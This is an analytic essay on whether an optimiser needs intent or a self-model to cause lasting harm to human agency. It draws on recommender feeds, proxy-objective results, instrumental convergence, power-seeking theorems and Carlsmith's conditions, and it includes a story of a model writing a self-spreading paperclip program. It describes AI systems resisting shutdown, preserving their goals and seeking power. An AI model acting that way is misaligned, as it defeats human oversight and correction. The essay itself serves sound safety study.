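# Whether an optimiser needs intent or a self-model to cause lasting harm to human agency

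## What the question asks and the terms it depends on

A recommender system is software that chooses what a person sees next on a website or app. Social media and video platforms use these systems and usually train them to increase something easy to count, such as clicks or minutes watched. Researchers in AI safety, which studies how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, often use recommender systems as an example in a dispute about what internal features a machine needs before it can permanently reduce people's power over their own lives.

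In an interview with the World Economic Forum, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that a feed of this kind does not know that human beings exist. For each person, it holds a record of the last hundred or thousand items shown and whether the person clicked on each. Training uses these records to adjust a policy, or rule for choosing the next item, so as to raise the rate of clicking over the long run. The policy can do this by finding what the person already likes, or by showing a chain of items that gradually makes the person more predictable. Russell believes that feeds have learned to change people in this way, at least according to mathematical models that he and others have built. He calls the outside data suggestive but inconclusive, because the companies do not share their records of trillions of weekly interactions.

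Even if he is right about the mechanism, people disagree about what the feed would have to know or want before the changes it makes in people amounted to lasting harm. Some say nothing at all, while others say a great deal, including some understanding that it is something people can switch off. Part of this disagreement is real, and part arises because people use the same words differently.

### Optimisers, proxies and side effects

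An optimiser, in the sense used here, is a process that reliably pushes its surroundings towards a narrow set of outcomes, whether or not it represents those outcomes. The idea comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), which defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting arrangements towards a much smaller set of target arrangements, and continues to do so when disturbed. A ball in a valley qualifies because it still ends up at the bottom after a shove, as does a tree, because it keeps growing after someone cuts off a branch. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. Nor does a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but would never bring back a molecule that got out.

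Optimisation in this sense does not require a mind. Flint considers whether a tree can "really" optimise without intention, and sets the question aside. He does allow for differences of degree between systems. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom of the valley can lift it over a barrier that would have stopped it rolling down, so the robot and ball together withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. A tiny change to the robot's memory can also give it a different target, whereas no tiny change to the ball would do so.

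This account is useful but not settled. *Defining optimization*, a research page from agent foundations (the theoretical study of goal-directed systems), reports that the field has no accepted formal definition. Flint's version also describes whole systems, and he doubts that one can always point to the part that does the optimising. That part is easy to identify when a robot moves a vase, but harder in a social media feed. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that a platform's effects result from its design and its users' behaviour together; one of its cases is American politicians who became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. The company also plays a part. In his BBC Reith Lectures, as Computing's *Social media* reports, Russell remarked that these simple algorithms cannot even protect themselves, "but fortunately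 they have corporations for that". The ranking code contains no representation of itself, but if the optimiser also includes the firm, it contains engineers and lawyers who know exactly what would shut it down. The dispute mostly concerns the code, but the answer can depend on what one counts as the optimiser.

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that designers set a system to improve, as a stand-in for what people want. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the weakness of such stand-ins with a toy example of a content feed. The user is equally likely to be in the mood for comedy or drama, and the system can detect which. It can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that matches the mood and anything addictive. The system scores 1 if the user watches and 0 if not. Always matching the mood scores 1 every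 time, and so does always showing addictive material, so training on the score alone favours neither policy.

Intent means acting in order to bring about an outcome. A side effect is an outcome that a system causes but that plays no part in why it acted. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, but destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The paper turns this reasoning into a formal test. Foreseeing a harm is therefore different from intending it, though many arguments about machines treat them as the same.

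The word "intent" also has a thin and a thick sense. A system shows thin intent in its behaviour if it changes what it does when the outcome is already secured. Thick intent requires beliefs and desires like a person's. We can say that a feed intends people to keep watching, in the thin sense, without implying that it wishes for anything.

A system can also have no aim to change people and still not protect them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), a paper on learning systems that alter their own future inputs (such as the users of a feed), distinguishes lacking an incentive to change someone's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. It argues that simply lacking the incentive to change them is often preferable, since people's preferences should be free to change in response to good arguments and evidence.

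### Human agency, and when its loss is irreversible

Human agency here means people's capacity to form their own aims and shape their future by acting on them. This is close to the working definition in *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025). *HumanAgencyBench* tests AI assistants and defines agency as a person's capacity to wilfully shape their future by acting in their environment. Disempowerment is a loss of agency, for one person or for people in general. A change of mind alone does not count as disempowerment, because ordinary teaching would then count too.

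Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, offer something closer to a measure. For them agency is forward-looking: it lies in having several worthwhile goals to choose from and the means to reach them. They write a person's total agency at time $t$ as a sum over the goals then open to that person,

$$F_t = \sum_i f(g_{i,t}),$$

where $f$ scores each goal by its contribution to long-term well-being and by the person's ability to achieve it. A plain sum has an obvious flaw, which they notice: a large gain on one goal can hide the complete loss of another. Their repair is to put a special weight on any goal whose score falls. As written, though, the weight multiplies whatever remains of the goal's score, so if a goal wholly out of reach scores zero, the weight does nothing in the very case it was meant for. The underlying idea does not depend on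 the algebra. Agency shrinks as options close, even for someone content with the options that remain.

Contentment is a poor guide to agency. Mitelut and colleagues draw on psychology and neuroscience to distinguish the sense of agency, which is the feeling of being in control, from actually being a cause of what happens. The feeling depends on a rough match between what a person expected and what followed, so they can feel in control even when something else has shaped the goal itself. A user may feel that they freely choose to scroll each evening and be mistaken about why they chose it.

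A loss is irreversible when the people affected cannot recover from it with the means left to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar standard, under which permanent disempowerment requires both the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of any realistic way to restore it. The paper distinguishes how much influence people have at a given moment, scored from 0 to 1, from the probability that they will keep or regain their agency. A population might have little influence today but be very likely to regain it, or have a fair amount but be very unlikely to keep it. The paper does not count people as disempowered merely because they do not supervise every action or understand every component of the systems around them.

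"Irreversible" is stricter than "hard to undo". The 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that regaining control of an AI system could be expensive or even impossible, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Expense alone does not make a loss permanent, but the loss is permanent in practice if the affected people can no longer afford to reverse it.

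### Five levels of inner equipment

People who ask what a system "knows" may mean very different things. It helps to sort these meanings by how much the system represents.

- No model. A thermostat measures the temperature and follows two rules: too hot, heating off; too cold, heating on. Russell counts it as an agent of the simplest kind. Nothing in it predicts anything.
- A model of the surroundings. A weather program predicts rain and contains nothing about what its forecasts do to the weather, which is fair enough, since they do nothing. A feed that predicts clicks while treating each user's tastes as fixed is close to this level, with less excuse.
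- A model in which the system's own actions are causes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) trains a model on past user data to predict how people's preferences would move under recommenders that no one has yet deployed. The paper wants designers to use such predictions to screen out bad shifts. A planner given the same predictions could use them to produce those shifts.
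- A model of itself as an object that can be stopped or copied. Ward and colleagues describe a robot sent to fetch coffee. Its plan includes getting beans, working the espresso machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. To plan that last step the robot must represent itself as something that is either running or stopped. This is what "self-model" means in the rest of the dispute, and it has nothing to do with consciousness.
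- Reflection on its own goals. A person who notices that the feed has taken over her evenings can ask whether she wants to want it, and give it up. A machine at this level could examine the objective it acts on and revise it as a result. The coffee robot might know everything about its off switch and never consider whether the coffee was worth the trouble.

A system's behaviour does not always reveal whether it models the people it affects. A feed trained for long-run clicks may act exactly as if it had worked out how each item changes people, even though it contains only a learned rule for which item to show after which history. The training process found by trial and error what a planner would have found by prediction. An observer may well be wrong to infer from the results that the system models its users' minds, or to infer from the rule's simplicity that the results must be mild.

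### What "needs" can mean, and which harm is at stake

The claim that an optimiser needs intent or a self-model to cause lasting harm to human agency has at least three readings. On the first, it is true by definition. Lying, as traditionally defined, includes an intention to deceive, so a system without intent cannot lie, even if it leaves people with false beliefs. Similarly, if "manipulation" is defined to include intent, a feed without intent cannot manipulate anyone, but this definition does not establish how much damage the feed can do.

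The claim may instead be about what happens in practice, in which case evidence can count for or against it. On this reading, the definition of "harm" allows something without a mind to cause it, but no real system without a self-model could keep the damage going, because people would notice and turn the system off.

The weakest reading is that internal capacities such as intent or a self-model make harm more likely or worse. Russell holds this kind of view about feeds. He thinks future systems that know people exist and have a particular psychology could be much more effective at changing them, so that "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". One clear case of a system without such capacities causing lasting harm to human agency would refute the claim that they are required, whether by definition or in practice, but it would not refute Russell's claim.

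The harm varies as well. A faulty thermostat that lets the pipes freeze does harm, but it doesn't reduce anyone's capacity to run their own life for longer than a bad week. A feed that takes up evenings someone meant to spend on other things does some harm to agency, which the person may be able to repair by deleting the app. Lasting harm to agency is a much stronger claim, and stronger still when it concerns people in general. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chat assistants, distinguishes the "situational disempowerment" it studies from the more permanent and structural kind that other authors fear from a gradual handover of society's work to machines.

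Some hold that strong optimisation of a bad proxy is enough on its own to cause lasting harm to human agency. Others hold that such harm requires a planner that knows its own situation and can therefore resist correction. A third view is that any system capable of such harm could also reflect on its goals, and would stop; critics reply that the damage could come first. A few recent papers focus mainly on the setting around the machine. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a permanent loss of agency, without malice, through institutions that come to treat human deliberation as a burden. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that the dangerous capability in a system that can only give advice is persistence, not intelligence.

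Several of these positions are compatible. Someone who cites the feed usually means that harm to agency can happen, in practice, without a self-model. Someone who insists on a self-aware planner is usually talking about lasting harm to people in general. Both can be right, and more studies of scrolling would not decide between them. *Policy myopia* contradicts the planner view directly, because it also concerns lasting harm to people in general, and claims that this could happen in practice without such a planner. It argues that delegation erodes human skills until people can no longer contest decisions, and no step in this argument requires a machine that knows it can be switched off. The argument is about institutions that do not exist yet, so its strength depends on whether each step would hold, especially the last, where a reversible loss becomes irreversible.

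## The view that optimisation alone is enough

Supporters of this view hold that a process can do permanent damage without wanting anything or representing itself. Lasting change, at least, can happen this way. Early photosynthetic bacteria, ancestors of today's cyanobacteria, used sunlight to split water and released oxygen as waste. They had no aim in this, and no model of the atmosphere or of themselves. Roughly 2.4 billion years ago, the oxygen began to build up in an atmosphere that had held almost none, and the atmosphere has never returned to its earlier state. The oxygen was probably poisonous to many of the microbes then alive, and microbes of that kind now live mostly where oxygen does not reach, such as deep mud and the guts of animals.

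So lasting, planet-wide change does not require intent or a self-model, but the case proves much less about human agency. People can sometimes notice a gas building up, trace it to its source and remove the source, which no microbe could do. The build-up of oxygen was also extremely slow by human standards, and it was a side effect of bacterial growth, so the bacteria were not pushing the air towards any particular state. To apply the case to people, one has to show that an optimiser would use up something they need to run their own lives, and that they would fail to stop it or repair the loss.

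### How a proxy uses up what it leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how an optimiser could use up things a person cares about. The person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot keeps increasing its score on that objective for as long as it can, and the model gives it no other features, such as beliefs, plans or a picture of the person.

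Two quantities are enough to show the effect. Let $a$ be the time people give to a service and $b$ their room to choose what else to do, with $a + b = 10$. The true value of a split is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so people want some of each, and each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The system raises only $a$.

| $a$ (what the system raises) | $b$ (room to choose) | True value |
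|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Up to $a = 5$ the designers get what they hoped for. After that the gain shrinks, but someone who only compares today with the first day will see no harm until $a$ passes 9. The last unit of $a$ then removes 0.84, more than the 0.47 the system had added at its peak.

Because $b$ plays no part in the system's objective, the system does not stop at 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If any $b$ were left, the system could still score higher by converting a little of it into $a$. People therefore lose choices as a side effect, because the extra $a$ comes from those choices.

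In this example the loss is limited because $b$ cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, in which true value ends up below any chosen level. This requires that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or makes the world worse, which is typical where returns diminish. It also requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage. When both conditions hold, the outcome does not depend on the optimisation method.

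Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. Suppose the feed starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. If the designers tell the system to raise revenue and quality, the total can climb to 20, when all four stand at 5. It then falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero. In the pair's simulation, the feed ended up worse than it began whichever two of the four the designers chose.

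These results assume that the proxy and the omitted good compete for the same resources, but often they don't. A tutoring program that raises a child's reading score, for example, probably gives the child more choices later. The results also concern only goods that the objective leaves out, while some writers draw a much broader lesson. Ruthenis (2022), in *Poorly-Aimed Death Rays*, compares a powerful AI to a crystal whose beam an engineer must fire through a tunnel at Jupiter. The engineer can never predict the beam's direction exactly, and if it even grazes the tunnel wall, it destroys the Earth. The crystal wants nothing, and Ruthenis thinks that people who worry about what an AI might want have misidentified the source of the danger. He grants that nothing in the analogy shows that it is valid.

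The two-quantity example suggests that small errors in the objective need not cause large losses. Suppose the designers include $b$ but slightly undervalue it, so that the system maximises $\sqrt{a} + 0.9\sqrt{b}$. It stops at about $a = 5.5$, where true value is 4.466 instead of the best possible 4.472. Leaving $b$ out reduces true value by 1.31, about two hundred times the loss from undervaluing it.

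It is hard to tell whether the gaps in real objectives are harmless. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that some gap between what developers want and what a trained system does is unavoidable. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want, and training misses part of what they do write down, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the search for the best settings stops early. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimise for it. Maier and colleagues say that because nobody has described the gap mathematically, nobody can distinguish it from the kind that becomes ruinous under strong optimisation, or say beforehand at what point that would happen. They conclude that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose systems. This is a decent reason for caution but a weaker reason to expect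 ruin, since being unable to tell the two kinds of gap apart does not show which kind a system has.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to prevent the loss. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, gains on the proxy are real gains, but this is difficult to arrange when nobody can list those attributes. Alternatively, people can step in at regular intervals to change the objective or switch the robot off. Each step then improves matters if the robot never gives anything up without a gain to its objective, people keep updating the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time, and the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

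In the two-quantity example, someone could stop the system at $a = 5$. Even at $a = 10$, they could give it a new objective that counts $b$, and nothing in the model would prevent the system from moving back. The proxy result alone therefore describes a loss that lasts only as long as the objective does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that their remedy depends on the robot not hindering people from adjusting its objective. The rest of the case for this view is largely about why a robot might hinder them.

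### Why an optimiser might resist correction

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 gave the best-known answer, instrumental convergence. They argued that some intermediate steps help with a very wide range of final goals, so we can expect many intelligent systems to take them. The usual example is staying in operation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Another example is getting money. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini imagine a system that proves mathematical theorems and could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

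Bales and colleagues point out that the argument from instrumental convergence only requires AI systems to be good at tasks that are useful for gaining power. The systems need not be conscious or have humanlike beliefs and desires. People who think optimisation is enough therefore see the argument as support for their view, although it does assume that the system pursues a goal.

Goal preservation is the intermediate step that would do most to make a loss permanent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains it with a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. If someone changed its goal to minimising that number, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. A feed that reasoned this way about watch time would resist the correction that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy depends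 on.

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality favours goal preservation. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires it, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* is closer to Bostrom's view. Gallow asks which choices rationality would favour if an agent's desires were random, and finds biases towards preserving those desires, leaving less to chance and keeping options open. The two positions are compatible, because a bias is weaker than a requirement. Gallow's result makes it reasonable to worry that an agent would resist changes to its goals, but it is much weaker than Bostrom's claim, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a machine superintelligence.

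Other supposed convergent steps are also open to doubt. Bales and colleagues report Peter Salib's argument that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals.

### A theorem about optimal policies

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this reasoning mathematically, using Markov decision processes. These are simplified worlds made up of states, the actions available in each state and the states those actions lead to. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues keep the world fixed and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

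For example, suppose an agent can end up in one of four permanent outcomes. It can either be shut down, which is one outcome, or keep running and pick any of the other three. If the rewards of the four outcomes are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome has a one-in-four chance of having the highest. Shutdown is therefore best for a quarter of reward functions, and avoiding it is best for three quarters. If the agent could choose among 99 outcomes in which it keeps running, avoiding shutdown would be best for 99 in 100.

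Turner and colleagues prove the theorem without drawing rewards at random. They take any reward function and shuffle which states receive which rewards. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of these, and the other 18 favour staying on. The theorem is that in a wide class of worlds, at least half of all such rearrangements favour the branch with more options. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the lower bound to three quarters for avoiding shutdown in the first paper's small example world. It also suggests that in Pac-Man, dying immediately is optimal for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

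Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of one half, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two lasting outcomes has a power of two thirds, the average of the better of two draws.

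Nothing in the proof requires a self-model. An optimal policy can be a table that lists an action for every state. The researchers define "off" as one of those states, and the listed actions can avoid it in the same way that they avoid a wall.

However, a real system has to arrive at such a table somehow. If people often switch it off during training, it can learn by trial and error to avoid being switched off. If nobody has ever used the switch, the system would have to generalise from something similar or use a self-model to work out what pressing the switch would do to it. The theorem shows which actions are best in a given world but not how a system finds them, so it does not settle whether a system without a self-model would learn to resist a kind of correction it has never encountered.

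Turner and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds, and they note that in complicated environments even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal. Designers also try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random. If Maier and colleagues are right that training always falls short of its objective, that is another reason not to apply the theorem directly to trained systems. In a further chapter of the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner aims to extend the theory to learned policies.

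Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. This gap matters more for human agency than the previous one, because keeping options open can be benign. In one of their examples, it gives a robot a reason not to break a vase.

### How far the argument gets

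Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power is useful for many goals from the claim that many agents are likely to pursue it. A much stronger claim is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even the first claim may need more support. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. For example, a bank account might raise a robot's chance of fetching coffee by one in a billion, but it isn't obvious that this gives the robot a reason to open one.

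Thorstad's bank example works best for agents that care about several things. A system with a single hard-coded proxy has no regard for others to hold it back. In Russell's best-known illustration of such a system, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can run trials on them. Thorstad put the scenario to GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot that he describes as far from the best available, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that people will not need to spell out goals so crudely for advanced systems. The exchange shows that the chatbot understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence of what a system would do under heavy pressure to raise a number. Thorstad also accepts that designers could badly mis-specify a reward that they have to hard-code, such as video watch time, so his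 reply leaves the concern about recommender systems largely unanswered.

Thorstad is more persuasive about the theorem. Suppose we replace the single shutdown outcome in the four-outcome world with nine states where the machine only counts sheep, and it can never leave them. Nine of the twelve outcomes are now harmless, so by the same counting three quarters of reward functions favour the harmless branch. Thorstad calls a world of this kind the Dreamland Problem. If counting predicts behaviour, designers can easily fix the problem by giving machines a Dreamland. If a sophisticated machine would treat the nine states as one because they are so similar, then counting outcomes was never a good guide to what it would do about shutdown. This objection is hard to answer as long as the argument rests on counting alone.

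Thorstad also objects to the shuffling of rewards. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 was unlikely to end up with those values swapped, because of their upbringing. Training could make such a swap unlikely for a machine too. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, but they still think it may be hard to specify a reward that does not encourage bad power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that power-seeking often produces useful results, so feedback meant to discourage it could end up rewarding it where nobody is watching closely.

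Some of the critics' results have a similar weakness. Bales and colleagues observe that Gallow's negative findings also assume that an AI's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. The goals that matter for safety are the ones real systems will have. People and training data shape those goals, and neither side's mathematics reveals much about them.

Two recent restatements make narrower predictions. In one, Tarsney defends a limited form of the claim that power is a convergent goal. He models an agent as choosing between positions, each of which makes certain outcomes available with certain probabilities. If one position offers everything another does and more, it is at least as good whatever the agent wants. But many positions can't be ranked this way. Owning a shipyard and owning a laboratory open different possibilities, and which gives an agent more useful power depends on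 what it is trying to do. In such cases the convergence claim predicts nothing. Tarsney argues that it predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense because a position from which an agent could bring about any outcome is at least as good as every alternative.

This makes the argument strongest for the most serious kind of harm, the lasting disempowerment of people in general. It does not show that any system will get such a chance. Tarsney himself is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, partly because alignment may not be especially hard.

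*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override a system as a disadvantage to that system whatever its goal, and derives this from premises about the system's persistence. Since the argument does not count goals or rely on a distribution over them, Gallow's objection to random desires does not apply, and the shuffling objection does not seem to either. But the paper concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to make a prediction. A system might have some reason to remove human control and much stronger reasons not to, like Thorstad outside the bank.

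### A dangerous answer from a model that wants nothing

All these arguments concern systems that already pursue goals. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay from 2022, tries to avoid that assumption by imagining a language model, a program trained to predict text, that is extremely capable but has no wants and no memory between answers. The model can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of coherent human thought at a time. It has no conception of itself as a particular thing in the world, and can identify itself as a language model only because the text it is given includes that fact.

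A user asks a language model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model replies with a short program that would prompt a language model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all of that code. The program uses an invented name for the language model because the model has no information about how it is being run. The user reads the program and decides not to run it.

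The essay then supposes that someone runs the program. It might crash, or just place a large number of orders. But one of its many copies might detect that the copies are poorly coordinated and write code to fix that, and the improved versions might spread across the available computers until they form a self-improving system devoted to paperclips. The original model did not have this as a goal. It produced the program because the program was a good answer to the question, and training had made it good at finding such answers. The essay's title refers to this idea that the danger lies in how good the answers are, and that agents are just an effective means a good answer may use. The essay credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, with a closely related idea, that the search through possible futures is itself closely tied to misalignment. The essay emphasises what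 a very capable system makes available, even when the system itself is not searching for anything.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safe just by ensuring that it has no desires. An obvious objection is that people can decline to run the program, but many have chosen otherwise. In the "language agents" that Tarsney describes, a person states an objective, a language model draws up a plan, and software carries out the plan automatically and updates it as results come in. The user in the story relied on reading the program before running it, and language agents don't include that check by default.

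The story supports less than its title suggests, though. Each step from a clumsy script to an unstoppable system is only something that might happen, and the essay doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. The runaway version also develops a self-model. Its copies inspect the computers they run on, realise that they are parts of a larger whole, and start to manage it. The essay grants that the structure would probably become an agent if it were smart enough to threaten everyone's existence. So in the story, a model with no self-model could start a disaster, but the disaster becomes hard to stop only after something in the process has begun to represent itself. Joe Carlsmith's widely discussed argument about power-seeking AI treats a system's understanding of how power would help its plans as a condition of the danger from the start.

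## The view that lasting harm needs a planner that knows its own situation

In the paperclip story, people lose the ability to stop the program only after its copies begin to represent themselves. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect lasting harm to work this way in general. They think an optimiser with no grasp of its own situation can do damage, but that people will find and fix it. Joe Carlsmith holds a moderate form of this view. The philosopher John Searle went much further and denied that a computer program could have any motives for people to fear.

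### Searle's argument from consciousness

Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books in October 2014. His case rested on an argument from his paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no program is enough by itself for thinking. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers might satisfy a native speaker, but the man understands none of them, and Searle thought a computer running a program was in the same position. He allowed that a machine could think if it had the causal powers of a brain. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) still uses the argument to distinguish what current AI does from human thought.

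In the review, Searle argued that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of anything. Superintelligent computers, he wrote, would likewise have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from a research institute concerned with AI risk, quotes him at length. He accepted that the right behaviour is enough for many purposes, such as flying an aeroplane, where it doesn't matter whether the computer is conscious. But he took the fear of superintelligence to be a fear of malice, and he thought real malice required consciousness.

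Searle accepted that people could use computers to do harm. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes a passage in which he finds it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, also reads him as still considering human misuse a danger, as it is with fire or nuclear reactions.

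Even if Searle is right about consciousness, AI is no safer. Deep Blue still compared moves by where they led, chose the ones that led towards checkmate, and beat Kasparov. If he blocked one line of attack, it could switch to another. A goal in this functional sense explains the machine's moves and predicts how it will respond to obstacles, just as a felt goal does for a human player. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, concludes that Searle has things backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Bostrom had never claimed otherwise, and MIRI points out that his book takes no position on whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

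Searle's distinction between simulating a thing and duplicating it also counts against his view here. He observed that a computer model of a heart pumps no blood, whereas an artificial heart does. A program that places trades is like the artificial heart, because the trades go through. In 2012 faulty code at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million, although the software had no conscious experience of trading.

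Consciousness would matter to the risk if only conscious systems could plan well enough to be dangerous. MIRI concedes that nobody can rule this out, since we don't know what problem consciousness evolved to solve. Searle did not argue that such planning requires consciousness, though, and his remarks about flying and driving suggest he thought competent behaviour was possible without it. His argument shows at most that a program cannot have thick intent, and does not settle what the program might do.

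### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker offers a reassurance that does not depend on consciousness. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he complains that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He attributes the cravings of human despots to natural selection in one species of primate, and says engineers have no need to reproduce them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued similarly in 2019 that the drive to dominate comes from our history as social primates and does not come with intelligence.

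Bostrom agrees with Pinker's premise that intelligence and goals are separate. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, and he notes that it gets support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. Pinker finds this separation comforting because a brilliant machine need not want power, but Bostrom worries that it need not care about people either and might still find power useful. An article in Scientific American adds that having a purpose would be enough to make a machine want to preserve itself, without that wish being innate or put there by people.

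Pinker and LeCun give good reasons not to expect domination as a final goal, but they do not rule it out as a means to some other goal. How much that matters depends on how far instrumental convergence holds, and Thorstad and others have shown that it has limits.

The evolutionary part of their argument also fits language models badly, because these models learn from text written by humans, who did evolve such drives. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that a model trained to continue human text could imitate human goals, including self-preservation. This imitation need not make a model seek domination, but the fact that a machine did not evolve is no longer enough to show that it lacks evolved drives.

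### Carlsmith's three conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) examines how AI systems might permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. His argument does not rely on consciousness or malice. He concentrates on systems that meet three conditions.

*Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. The system can consist of many smaller systems working together. A system without advanced capability might seek power, but people would stop it.

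*Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, qualifies because it looks ahead and picks moves by where they lead. A thermostat and a forest fire do not qualify. Nor does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it writes the plan to promote an objective of its own. Carlsmith's condition covers any system whose behaviour is close enough to planning for the same predictions to hold, whether or not it "actually" plans. A planner can take a step now because of what the step will allow later, so the prospect of gaining power can affect what it does.

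A system has *strategic awareness* if the model it plans with represents reasonably accurately what gaining and keeping power over people and the environment would lead to. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it tried to stop humans turning it off, and whether it would use that prediction in its plans. AlphaGo fails because its model contains only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too. A system needs a self-model to pass, because its model of the world has to include itself as something people can turn off.

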